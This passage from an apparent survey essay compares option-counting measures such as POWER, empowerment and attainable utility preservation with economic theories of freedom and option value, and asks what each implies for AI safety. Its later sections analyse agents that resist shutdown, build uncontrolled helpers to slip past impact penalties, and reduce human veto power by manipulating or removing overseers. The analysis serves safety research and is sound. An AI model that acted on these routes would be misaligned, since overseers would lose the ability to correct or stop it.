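In Off, A and B, a safe policy can choose evenly among four buttons at every step, which gives a total discounted entropy of ln 4 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 13.86. On the ledge, only one button is safe, so the first step adds no entropy and the later steps add 0.9 × 13.86 ≈ 12.48. If the robot can reach n end states, POWER is n/(n + 1) and two-step empowerment is log₂ n, with n equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5 in the four places.

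The AUP figures assume that doing nothing at the starting point leads to Off. There are seven auxiliary goals, one for each end state except Off, and a goal counts as 1 if the robot can still reach that state and stay there. Doing nothing makes all seven unreachable, so the penalty for any other choice is the number of goals that remain reachable. AUP usually divides the penalty by the total attainable utility after doing nothing, but here that total is zero. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action. If going to A is the mild action, the penalties become 0, 1, 2 and 2.5.

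### Counting actions and counting outcomes

Viable actions and discounted entropy both measure what the robot can press. Unless the designer lists Off as a failure, it therefore scores as high as B, even though the buttons in Off do nothing. POWER, empowerment and AUP measure what the robot can bring about. They give Off the lowest number and the ledge the highest, which for AUP means the largest penalty.

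The ledge has the most POWER because crashing counts as an option, and nothing in the definition of POWER marks it as a failure. From B the robot can end up in four places, and from the ledge it can end up in those four or in Crash. With independent uniform rewards, Crash is the best of the five for one in five reward functions.

The ledge is also the only one of the four places where a faulty button could destroy the robot. Suppose one press in ten misfires and has the effect of a button picked at random. A robot trying to get from the ledge to B then crashes 7.5% of the time, while a misfire in A or B only takes it to another room.

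Λ shows this danger most clearly, falling from 4 to 1. Discounted entropy falls by only 10%, because the robot spends just one step on the ledge, and with γ = 0.99 it would fall by 1%. Without the restriction to safe policies, the ledge would also score 13.86, for the same reason that falling off the unfenced cliff did not reduce the agent's entropy.

Changing a measure's time horizon can also change the ranking. In one step from the ledge, the robot can reach either Crash or one particular room of B, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit, compared with 2 bits in B. Under POWER, the ledge scores higher than B only when γ is above about 0.86. A lower γ gives more weight to the first step, when the robot can reach four places from B but only two from the ledge.

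An average over many goals also doesn't show how often those goals disagree. Turner and colleagues point out that their results compare states in pairs, and that the reward functions that support one comparison may not support another. In this world, A is better than Off for two thirds of uniformly drawn reward functions, and B is better than A for two thirds, but only 8 in 21 (38%) rank B above A and A above Off.

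The AUP penalties depend heavily on what happens if the robot does nothing. If inaction led to B instead of Off, the penalties would be 4 for Off, 6 for A, 0 for B and 1 for the ledge. The ledge penalty would be small because the robot could still reach every room in B and would gain only the ability to crash. If AUP counted only losses, the ledge penalty would be 0.

### Can POWER register the danger?

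The obvious correction is to give Crash a low reward. If that reward is always 0, the ledge's POWER falls to 4/5, the same as B's. Lowering it further has no effect, because POWER assumes the robot follows the best policy for each goal, and that policy already avoids Crash.

POWER drops further only if the model also includes mistakes. The table shows the results when one press in ten misfires, γ is near 1, and rewards are uniform in every state except Crash.

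| Assumptions | Off | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash pays 0, no misfires | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Crash pays 0, one press in ten misfires | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Crash pays −1, one press in ten misfires | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the ledge ranks below both wings, as it should in a safety measure. But the designer had to specify that crashing is bad, how bad it is, and how often the buttons fail. Λ requires only the first, though it doesn't distinguish a rare misfire from a common one.

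### Counting one option twice

A count depends on what the modeller treats as separate. A fifth button in wing A would add to a count of buttons even if it did the same thing as one of the other four. Similarly, if one of A's rooms has a lamp that turns its walls red or blue, and the modeller treats the red room and the blue room as two states, the robot can choose among three states in A instead of two.

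| Score for A | Original | Fifth button | Room split by wall colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viable actions | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Discounted entropy, γ = 0.9 | 13.86 | 16.09 | 13.86 |
| POWER, γ near 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Two-step empowerment, in bits | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| AUP penalty, one goal per end state | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The extra button affects only the measures that count actions, and the wall colour affects only those that count outcomes. As with the sheep-counting states in Dreamland, enough lamps would give A more POWER than B or the ledge.

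POWER rises because the rewards are independent, so the red room and the blue room differ from each other as much as either differs from the room next door. Red has the higher reward under half of all goals, and blue under the other half. If no goal depended on the colour, POWER would stay at 2/3, and if half of them did, it would be about 0.71. The empowerment figure assumes that the robot can sense the colour. The AUP penalty rises only if the designer adds a goal for the new state, so a fixed list of goals prevents this kind of inflation.

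The wall colour also affects how high POWER can go. Turner and colleagues prove that no state's POWER can exceed the expected value of the highest reward in the world. This world has ten states, including the starting point and the ledge, so the limit is 10/11 with uniform rewards. Describing any part of the world in more detail adds states and raises the limit, so a POWER of 0.8 in one model isn't comparable with 0.8 in another.

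However, Λ is sometimes right to count duplicate buttons. If a second button on the ledge led to B, two out of five buttons would be safe instead of one out of four, and the chance that a randomly chosen button is fatal would fall from 75% to 60%. The duplicate would therefore protect a robot whose buttons misfire at random, though it would make no difference to one that always presses the button it intends to.

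### Units and the encoding of actions

When the actions form a continuous range, Λ is the size of the viable part of that range, so it depends on the units. Changing the scale of the units doesn't affect how states rank. In the running simulation by Heim and colleagues, for example, measuring the leg's landing angle in degrees instead of radians would make Λ about 57 times as large in every state. A designer who required a minimum Λ of 0.1 radians would have to change that minimum to 5.7 degrees.

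A nonlinear change in how actions are measured can reverse which of two states looks safer. Suppose the viable thrusts for a hovering craft run from 0 to 0.5 in one state and from 0.6 to 1 in another. The lengths of these ranges are 0.5 and 0.4, so the first state looks safer. Recording the square of the thrust instead doesn't change what the craft can do, but the ranges become 0 to 0.25 and 0.36 to 1. Their lengths are now 0.25 and 0.64, so the second state looks safer.

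Engineers do make such changes. A propeller's thrust grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a controller that sets speed and one that sets thrust encode the same actions differently. Dividing by the full range doesn't help, because viable shares of 50% and 40% in speed become 25% and 64% in thrust. Entropy has the same problem, since the highest entropy of a continuous choice is the logarithm of the range's length.

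If one viable range contains the other, the comparison is the same in every encoding. Thrusts from 0 to 0.7 include all those from 0 to 0.5, so the larger range stays at least as long however the designer relabels them. In other cases, the length is meaningful only as room for error, and the sensible units are those that make the machine's errors about the same size everywhere. If the motor can be off by 0.1 units of thrust at any setting, the designer should measure thrust rather than its square.

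In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment is too sensitive to how actions are encoded. Adding duplicate buttons doesn't change it, but changing how much each press does can. Suppose an engineer replaces the four buttons with sixteen, each of which performs two of the old moves in sequence. The ledge's one-step empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2.32 bits, from below B's to above it, although the robot has gained no new abilities.

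### Why counting looks reasonable

Economists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure how much freedom a person has. They compare opportunity sets, which are the sets of alternatives a person can choose from. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such a ranking:

1. **Indifference between no-choice situations:** Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
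2. **Strict monotonicity:** A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. **Independence:** Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that only one reflexive and transitive ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks sets by their number of options.

The single options a, b, c and d all tie by the indifference axiom. Since {a} ties with {c}, adding b to both shows that {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Since {b} ties with {d}, adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. So {a, b} and {c, d} tie, although they have no option in common. The same steps work for larger sets, so all sets of equal size tie. Strict monotonicity then puts {a, b} above {a}, and adding c to both puts {a, b, c} above {a, c}. Repeating these steps puts every larger set above every smaller one.

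When γ is near 1, POWER with independent uniform rewards ranks sets of end states by how many the robot can reach and stay in. A single end state has a POWER of 1/2 whatever it is, and each additional one raises POWER by an amount that depends only on how many there already are. Empowerment over enough steps gives the same ranking. POWER is mathematically more elaborate than a count, but with these rewards the objections to counting also apply to it.

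Pattanaik and Xu criticized the rule too, calling it naive. According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem. Each axiom looks plausible, but the conclusion does not, so at least one axiom must be rejected.

### Options of unequal worth

In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) objects to the indifference axiom. One option might guarantee a person enough food and basic liberties, while another means starvation and severe restrictions. It seems wrong to treat these as equal just because each is the only option in its set.

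Her alternative gives every option a positive weight and compares the totals. It still satisfies strict monotonicity and independence, but different weights produce different rankings. If each room in A has a weight of 5 and each room in B a weight of 1, A beats B by 10 to 4. She proves that one set ranks above another under every such weighting only when it contains all of the other's options and at least one more.

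This leaves very little agreement about the robot's world. Off, A and B have no available end states in common, so suitable weights could put them in any order. Only the ledge's lead over B holds under all positive weights, because the ledge offers everything B does and Crash as well. Klemisch-Ahlert suggests using weights to reduce the influence of unacceptable options, but even a weight of 0.01 for Crash would leave the ledge's total at 4.01, still above B's 4.

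*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson, 2020) states a condition that would rule out even this small advantage. Adding an option should not increase the intrinsic value of a person's freedom of choice if every rational person must prefer all the existing options to the new one. If Crash is such an option, the ledge should score no higher than B.

That condition conflicts with the indifference axiom. Suppose everyone prefers a certain room to Crash. Gustafsson's condition implies that having both is no better than having the room alone. The indifference axiom implies that the room alone is no better than Crash alone. Adding the room to Crash would therefore be no improvement, which contradicts strict monotonicity. Setting the reward for Crash to 0 avoids the contradiction because the indifference axiom no longer holds. Crash alone then has a POWER of 0, while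 any room alone has 1/2.

Van Hees thinks that people's preferences affect what freedom is worth but not how much of it there is. On this view, the ledge could offer more freedom than B without being a better place to stand. A safety measure, however, has to account for what the options are worth, because an extra possible future for the robot could be a crash.

### Options that are nearly the same

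Pattanaik and Xu themselves objected to the independence axiom because it ignores similarity. In their example, the indifference axiom says that having only a train offers the same freedom as having only a blue car. If a red car is added to each, the independence axiom implies that the train and the red car offer the same freedom as the two cars. Most people would say that the train and the car offer more. The red and blue rooms in A are like the two cars, but POWER with independent rewards treats them as if they were a car and a train.

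One fix is to group similar options and count the groups, as Pattanaik and Xu did in later work. Van Hees replies that similarity comes in degrees. Under Pattanaik and Xu's rule, a blue train and a red bus would offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine, if the items in each pair count as dissimilar.

Klemisch-Ahlert instead considers the range of options. She represents options as points in space, and a new point adds freedom only if it lies outside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the existing points. Van Hees objects that people allowed to express only the most extreme left-wing and right-wing opinions would then have as much freedom of speech as people who could also express everything in between. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this consequence because she thinks the extreme opinions mainly determine this kind of freedom.

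POWER already treats the robot's use of time this way, since dividing its time between two rooms is a dominated option if it could stay in either. But each new state adds its own dimension to this space, so the blue room lies outside the range of the existing options, however closely it resembles the red one.

The remaining approach is to measure exactly how different the options are. Van Hees replaces independence with a condition that makes the benefit of a new option depend on its distance from the options already in the set. If two sets tie, the one further from the new option gains more from it. If one set already ranks higher and is at least as far from the new option, it still ranks higher after the option is added to both.

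This also leads to a contradiction. Four holidays in Greece last one, two, three and four weeks, and the distance from a set is the distance to its nearest member. The one-week and four-week holidays tie when each is the only option. The three-week holiday is further from the one-week holiday than from the four-week one, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}. The two-week holiday is one week away from both of these sets, so adding it to both keeps their order, and {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}. But if the two-week holiday is added first and the three-week holiday second, the same reasoning shows that {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}.

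Using the distance to the furthest member also leads to a contradiction, as do the other definitions van Hees examines. He notes that the philosopher Ian Carter rejects the starting point that more varied options make a person freer. A designer could still decide case by case which differences matter, for example by using only rewards that ignore wall colour. The POWER of A would then be 2/3 again, but only because the designer had decided to count the two colours as one option.

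## Option size as a floor, a penalty or a goal

A count of options doesn't measure the value of keeping them open. Economists developed a separate theory of that value for decisions about building on wild land. A planner can delay flooding a valley but can't undo it. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in a separate paper, showed that this gives the planner an extra reason to wait if more information is coming. Arrow and Fisher called the value of that information quasi-option value.

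### What it is worth to wait

Suppose the delivery robot could drill through a wall to make a shortcut. With probability 0.6 the wall is an ordinary partition, and the shortcut is worth 10. Otherwise the wall holds up the floor above, and drilling causes irreversible damage, a loss of 10. The robot's owner could also wait for an engineer's report, which would establish which kind of wall it is, but the delay would mean a loss of 1.

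- Drilling now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Waiting for the report, then drilling only if the wall is a partition, is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.
- Waiting without getting a report, then drilling anyway, is worth 2 − 1 = 1.

The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with and without the report, which is 5 − 1 = 4. If B is the uncertain benefit of acting, the general formula is

quasi-option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

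where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the choice is worth to someone who learns B before choosing, and the second is what it is worth to someone who has to choose on the average. The difference is never negative, because a person who knows B can still make the choice they would have made without knowing it.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. In the example, the net benefit is 5 − 2 = 3. If the delay reduced the payoff by 5 instead of 1, waiting for the report would be worth only 1 and the robot should drill at once, although the quasi-option value would still be 4. Irreversibility is therefore a reason against acting, but the losses from delay can outweigh it.

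Arrow and Fisher thought of quasi-option value as a tax on the irreversible action. An owner who forgets about the report compares 2 for drilling with 1 for waiting, and drills. A tax of 4 reduces the value of drilling to −2, so the owner correctly waits. An impact penalty works the same way, subtracting an amount for lost options from the reward. But Fisher and Hanemann accept that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately, because it can only be obtained from a full analysis of the decision. A designer who could calculate the correct penalty would already know whether the agent should act.

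Economists who study business investment define the value of waiting as the gain from being able to postpone a project, compared with the best choice available if it can't be postponed. Fisher (1997) argues in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this is formally equivalent to quasi-option value. In the drilling example, however, the investment definition gives 5 − 2 = 3, while quasi-option value is 4. In general, the two are equal only if the owner would have waited even with no prospect of learning anything.

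### Who learns and who chooses

The OECD, an organisation that advises governments on economic policy, says quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Fisher adds that the decision maker must still be free to act on the information when it arrives. If drilling were reversible, so that the robot could refill the hole at no cost as soon as the wall turned out to matter, drilling now would be worth 6 and the owner would have no reason to wait.

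With an AI system, one party may learn the answer while another decides what to do. The table shows how much waiting is worth to the robot's owner in that case.

| What happens after the wait | Value to the owner |
|---|---|
| The owner reads the report and the robot follows the owner's decision | 5 |
| Nobody learns anything and the robot drills | 1 |
| The owner reads the report but the robot drills regardless | 1 |
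| The robot reads the report and drills only if drilling harms the owner | −5 |

Turner's model of correction assumes the case in the top row. In the bottom row, the robot has kept its options open and learned what it needed to know, but the owner would have been better off if the robot had drilled at the start.

The report arrives whether or not the robot drills, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. Under dependent learning, an agent can find out the answer only by acting. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the Californian coast to sell, whereas biologists can study a plant's medicinal uses without clearing the land it grows on. Dependent learning strengthens the case for acting, but a small step may be enough. A test hole that reveals the answer, takes as long as the report and does a tenth of the damage would be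 worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 − 1 = 4.6. An agent that refuses every irreversible step, however small, may never find out what its options are worth.

The original results also cover only all-or-nothing choices, or benefits that grow in proportion to the size of the project. When a decision maker can choose any size, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour a smaller commitment now. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it favours one if information becomes more valuable as the decision maker becomes more flexible. It doesn't if the decision maker is very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

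### Uncertainty about what one will want

People also keep options open because they don't know what they will want. The economist David Kreps modelled this in 1979. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain the model with someone who has to pick a dinner menu months in advance and will choose a dish from it on the night. The value of menu x is

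V(x) = Σ_s max over b in x of U(b, s)

where b is a dish, s is a taste the person might have on the night, and U(b, s) is how much they would then enjoy the dish. Suppose they will be in the mood for either fish or steak, and the matching dish is worth 10 and the other 0. A menu with one dish has a value of 10, and a menu with both has a value of 20. Someone who is certain to want fish gains nothing from the steak.

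POWER has the same form, with reward functions instead of tastes and the agent's possible futures instead of dishes. Kreps's formula assumes that the person with the taste also picks the dish. A designer who is unsure which reward function is right therefore has a reason to want a long menu, provided the agent will choose from it on the designer's behalf. An agent that is sure of its own goal doesn't have this reason.

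Dekel and colleagues point out that a person who prefers menus only for being longer satisfies Kreps's conditions, but that several different sets of possible tastes would explain this preference, so it doesn't reveal what the person thinks they might want. They also drop Kreps's assumption that adding options never makes a menu worse, because people sometimes want to commit themselves or avoid temptation. The designer of an AI system has another reason to prefer a short menu, since the agent may choose something the designer would not.

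### Three uses of the same count

Suppose a robot can enter four rooms. A key on a desk would open twelve more, and a person is about to lock two of the four. The robot's behavior depends on how its designer uses the number of rooms it can enter.

| Use of the count | Does the robot have a reason to take the key? | Does it have a reason to stop the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: keep at least three rooms open | No | Yes |
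| Penalty for any change, compared with doing nothing | Only if the key earns more reward than the penalty costs | Only if stopping the person earns more reward than the penalty costs |
| Goal: keep as many rooms open as possible | Yes | Yes |

A floor gives the robot no reason to seek access to more rooms than the minimum. But the robot has to resist anyone who would leave it with fewer, including people with a good reason to lock the doors. The designer can reduce this problem by setting a low floor or by counting only options that people don't want to take away, such as the option to avoid falling off a ledge.

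Uncertainty also weakens the limit on ambition, because a stricter guarantee of keeping enough options requires more spare ones. Suppose people lock each room with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. With four rooms, the robot has a 94.8% chance of keeping at least three open. If the designer requires a 99.9% chance, the robot needs seven rooms, which gives it a reason to take the key.

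A penalty for any change discourages the robot from taking the key. It also gives the robot no reason to stop the person, because the two rooms would be locked if it did nothing. If the penalty covered only losses, the robot could take the key and stop the person without being penalized for either. Even when taking the key is penalized, the robot will still take it if its task reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

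Setting the penalty too high makes the agent passive. In the drilling example, a penalty of 4 is right if the report is coming. If no report will ever come, the right penalty is 0 and the robot should drill for an expected gain of 2, but with a fixed penalty of 4 it never will. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty's weight until the agent becomes useful, but this calibrates the penalty to the task rather than to what people are likely to learn.

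An agent whose goal is to have as many options as possible seeks power by definition, if power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so showing this doesn't require a theorem about most reward functions. It also lacks an ordinary agent's reason to stop collecting options. An agent that wants to deliver a parcel will eventually go to one room and give up the others. An agent that maximises empowerment gains one bit each time the number of rooms it can reach doubles, whether it starts with four or four thousand, and it loses empowerment if it commits to a single room.

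### Shutdown as a failure or as a safe state

Whether a floor makes the robot resist shutdown depends on the failure set. Suppose a warning light shows that a person will switch the robot off at the next step. The robot can carry on working, wait, or disable the switch.

| What the designer counts as a failure | Permitted actions | Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Crashing | Carry on, wait or disable the switch | 3 |
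| Crashing or being off | Disable the switch | 1 |
| Crashing or having a switch that doesn't work | Carry on or wait | 2 |

If being off counts as a failure, the floor requires the robot to disable its switch. If only crashing counts as a failure, the floor doesn't affect that choice, which then depends on the robot's task reward. In the bottom row, the designer uses the same mathematics to protect the switch. Gunter and colleagues went further and treated shutdown as a safe state that the agent has to reach.

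An agent that seeks entropy has a reason to resist shutdown if it can't collect entropy after being switched off. The maximum occupancy agent of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues can't, so it tries to stay alive. Suppose such an agent can accept shutdown or resist it, and resisting leads to a life with four harmless actions at every step, which has a value of 13.86 at γ = 0.9. Under its usual rule for choosing actions, the chance that it accepts shutdown depends on how the designer models being off.

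| How the designer models being off | Value of being off | Chance that the agent accepts shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 0 | 1 in 262,145 |
| Four buttons that do nothing | 13.86 | 1 in 2 |
| Eight buttons that do nothing | 20.79 | 512 in 513 |

The robot is equally useless in all three cases, yet a bookkeeping choice takes it from almost certainly resisting shutdown to almost certainly accepting it. Massiani and colleagues observe that if an agent can't collect entropy after a failure, this amounts to an extra penalty for failing. The penalty helps when the failure is a fall from a cliff, but does harm when a person using the off switch counts as a failure.

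A designer who wants the indifference to shutdown shown in the middle row can't get it everywhere with one fixed value. With four dead buttons in the off state, an agent that has only two actions per step while running is 512 times as likely to accept shutdown as to resist it. With eight actions per step, it is 512 times as likely to resist, so the agents with the most options would be the hardest to switch off.

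Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to protect the switch without relying on such a balance. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five separate scores, in this order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. having little impact, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation (AUP)
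5. doing its task

The second score falls whenever an action changes the probability that the switch works. Nayebi sets the weights far enough apart that the agent can't make up for ignoring people by doing its task better. The gap between weights works like a floor on people's ability to stop the agent, while the AUP penalty, which has a lower weight, covers other lost options. In a single-round game, Nayebi proves that an agent maximising the weighted total always waits for approval and leaves the switch alone.

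The extension to many rounds is much weaker than it looks, because it excludes the far-sighted agents that have the most to gain from staying on. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the five weights, with the last multiplied by the largest possible task score. One of these margins can't exceed the weight on low impact, and M is more than four times that weight because the three scores ranked above low impact have larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent gives the step after next a weight of at most about 0.01. For the agents the guarantee does cover, the bound on the probability of failure grows more than ninefold with every extra round.

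### Capability passed to other systems

If the count covers only the agent's own options, all these uses of it have the same gap, because the agent can build or launch another system and let that system gain the abilities instead.

Suppose the robot is penalised whenever it becomes able to enter more rooms. It builds a drone that can enter all sixteen and programs it to ignore further instructions. The robot itself can still enter only four rooms, so it isn't penalised. If the drone took orders, the robot could send it anywhere, so the robot's attainable utility would rise and it would be penalised. The penalty therefore favours the drone the robot can't control, which is also the one people should worry about more.

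Attainable utility makes the gap wider because it describes what the robot could achieve if it switched to an auxiliary goal. The robot can program the drone to help or hinder the robot whenever it pursues such a goal, just enough to keep its attainable utility constant. The drone can act without restriction at all other times. With a stepwise baseline, the robot can then do nothing for the rest of the episode, which by definition incurs no penalty, while the drone carries out the task.

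A baseline that runs from the start of the episode closes part of the gap. If the drone smashes a vase, the robot can no longer reach states where the vase is whole, so a measure such as relative reachability still detects the damage. The drone's power is harder to detect. A penalty for lost options can therefore remain partly effective when the agent has helpers, while a penalty meant to stop the agent from gaining power loses most of its effect.

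Researchers have considered several repairs. One measures how well the agent could do its actual task, instead of an auxiliary goal, because any helper worth building should improve that ability. But the agent could design the helper to hold the agent back temporarily, so that the measured ability never rises. This repair also removes the protection against side effects that the auxiliary goals provided.

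Another approach is to penalise the agent when anyone, including the agent, becomes better able to achieve the goal. The agent would then have a reason to keep people from improving their abilities. Counting only systems the agent has created avoids this problem but requires a definition of such a system. It might be a simple machine, or even a boulder the agent has set rolling, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could achieve with a different goal.

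Nayebi requires every system that the agent launches to meet the same conditions as the agent, and the proof assumes that the agent copies its five scores unchanged into each new system. Copying itself is also the easiest way for a software agent to get a capable helper. To make a capable helper with different values, the agent would have to solve its own version of the AI control problem. This is somewhat reassuring about sophisticated helpers, but less so about simple ones.

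People can't always check that a new system meets the conditions. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break them. The proof uses an agent that runs a given computer program and misbehaves only if the program finishes. Deciding whether this agent will ever misbehave means deciding whether the program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but the drone could still break the conditions after those steps.

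### Does the value of options make an agent restrained?

Some writers on alignment have recently argued that an advanced agent would choose to restrain itself. They reason that it can't foresee which resources, abilities or even goals will matter to it in the distant future, so it should avoid closing off possibilities. People, other AI systems and ecosystems produce ideas and discoveries that it couldn't produce alone, so on this view coercing or destroying them would reduce its options. The agent would intervene only to prevent a greater loss.

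In the drilling example, if the wall is a partition with probability p, drilling now is worth 20p − 10 and waiting for the report is worth 10p − 1. The robot should therefore drill at once if p is above 0.9. It loses its reason to wait once it is certain enough, and a more capable agent may be less uncertain about many things. The argument also protects people because of what they contribute to the agent's future. Its proponents accept that this protection is conditional, and that nobody yet knows how to measure the space of possible futures.

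*The Veto Variable* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about people's power to stop an agent. It considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and expects no benefit from human correction. If people override the agent with probability v, and an override costs it L on average, their veto reduces its expected success by

d = vL

If v is 5% and L is 80, for example, the agent expects to lose 4 to the veto. Reducing v to 1% would cut that loss by 3.2, so the agent has a reason to do it by any method that loses it less than 3.2. It could behave so well that nobody wants to intervene, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, or remove them. The argument doesn't determine which of these methods would lose it the least.

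A goal that requires human welfare rules out destroying humanity, but it doesn't rule out manipulating the people who can veto the agent's actions. These overseers are usually a tiny share of everyone whose welfare counts. If an agent cared about the total welfare of eight billion people, manipulating 1,000 overseers would reduce that total by at most about one part in eight million, even if it ruined their lives. This calculation fails if the agent treats people's autonomy as a constraint it must never violate, or if everyone is worse off when nobody can hold the agent to account.

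The paper concedes that the basic claim is almost true by definition given its assumptions, and that researchers disagree about how many real systems would meet them. The sign of d can also change. If people step in 5% of the time and improve the outcome by 40 on average when they do, their oversight is worth 2 to the agent. This can happen because the agent is unsure of its goal, or because it is sure but expects people to catch its mistakes.

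The two arguments therefore differ more in how the agent expects to learn than in how they treat options. An agent that expects people to tell it something it needs to know has a reason to keep them able to correct it. If it expects to find the answer through its own research, it has a reason to preserve its own options but not theirs. It could even follow both arguments at once, by keeping people alive and inventive for their ideas while preventing them from ever using the off switch.

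## Measuring people's options instead of the agent's

A designer can have an AI system protect or enlarge people's options instead of its own. In the purest version, the system needs no information about what anyone wants, because it is designed to make many goals reachable at once.

### Helping without guessing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which is how much information the person's actions can carry into later states. In the paper's opening example, a robot operates four doors. One is too small for the person to fit through, and two others lead to the same place. A robot that guesses the person's goal may open the wrong door, while one that maximises the person's empowerment opens two doors that lead to different places. Opening the other doors would not increase the person's empowerment further.

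The assistant's reward is

R = R_original + c · (empowerment of the person)

where R_original covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment.

Du and colleagues tested this in a grid where a simulated person was surrounded by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. They compared this assistant with ones that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps those trials took.

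| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

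Goal inference was faster when it worked, but it failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so the block stayed there. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block.

They also ran a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. The players shared the controls with an assistant that couldn't see the site. Computing empowerment was too slow for live play, so the researchers instead gave the assistant an extra reward based on the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random simulations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this assistant and 17% with one trained without the extra reward. The assistant had learned to slow and steady the lander. When the researchers gave the extra reward too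 much weight, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, which kept many landing sites within reach but prevented a landing.

### Influence under actual behaviour

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the maximum in the definition of empowerment with the person's actual behaviour. Their effective empowerment is

expected value of Σ_t γ^t I(A_t; S⁺ | s_t)

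where A_t is the person's action at step t and S⁺ is a randomly chosen later state. A neural network can estimate this from recorded behaviour, without simulating every possible sequence of actions.

Effective empowerment depends on a person's habits as well as their opportunities. Suppose a person has two buttons that lead to different rooms. Their empowerment is 1 bit, but if they press the left button 97% of the time, their effective empowerment is at most 0.19 bits. An assistant could therefore raise the score by giving the person more influence, or just by leading them into situations where they act less predictably.

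Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the simulated partner scored 91 points with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, 39 with one that inferred rewards and 5 with one that used the earlier method of Du and colleagues. With their assistant, it scored 72 in the second kitchen and 8.4 in the third, compared with 59 and 6.0 with the random one.

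They also prove that, for a sufficiently far-sighted measure, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain level of reward, averaged over reward functions drawn uniformly at random. The proof assumes that the person could reach every state. Because the guarantee is for an average, it doesn't apply to the one goal a particular person has. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children for this reason.

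### Training language models to stop at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block of code that starts well but later includes a choice the programmer didn't want. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and leave the next real choice to the programmer.

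The method starts from existing programs and cuts each one at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the text that follows. The assistant trains on the longest continuation whose combined probability is above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold the designer chooses. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.55. With η = 0.32, the cut-off is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

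The link to empowerment is an upper bound, because an action can't carry more information into the future than its own entropy. Predictable text therefore gives its author little influence. Unpredictable text may also give little influence. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does, and the method would still leave that choice to the programmer.

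Ellis and colleagues first used larger language models as simulated programmers on 554 competition problems. The table gives the share of problems solved with each assistant and with the best alternative version of that assistant. The alternatives included the untrained model and models trained on continuations of a fixed length.

| Assistant | Gemma-3-27B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama-3.3-70B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
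|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, though by very different margins. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but only one of the pairings here comes close to that. None of the comparisons included a simulated programmer working alone, so the results show which assistant was better but not how much any of them helped.

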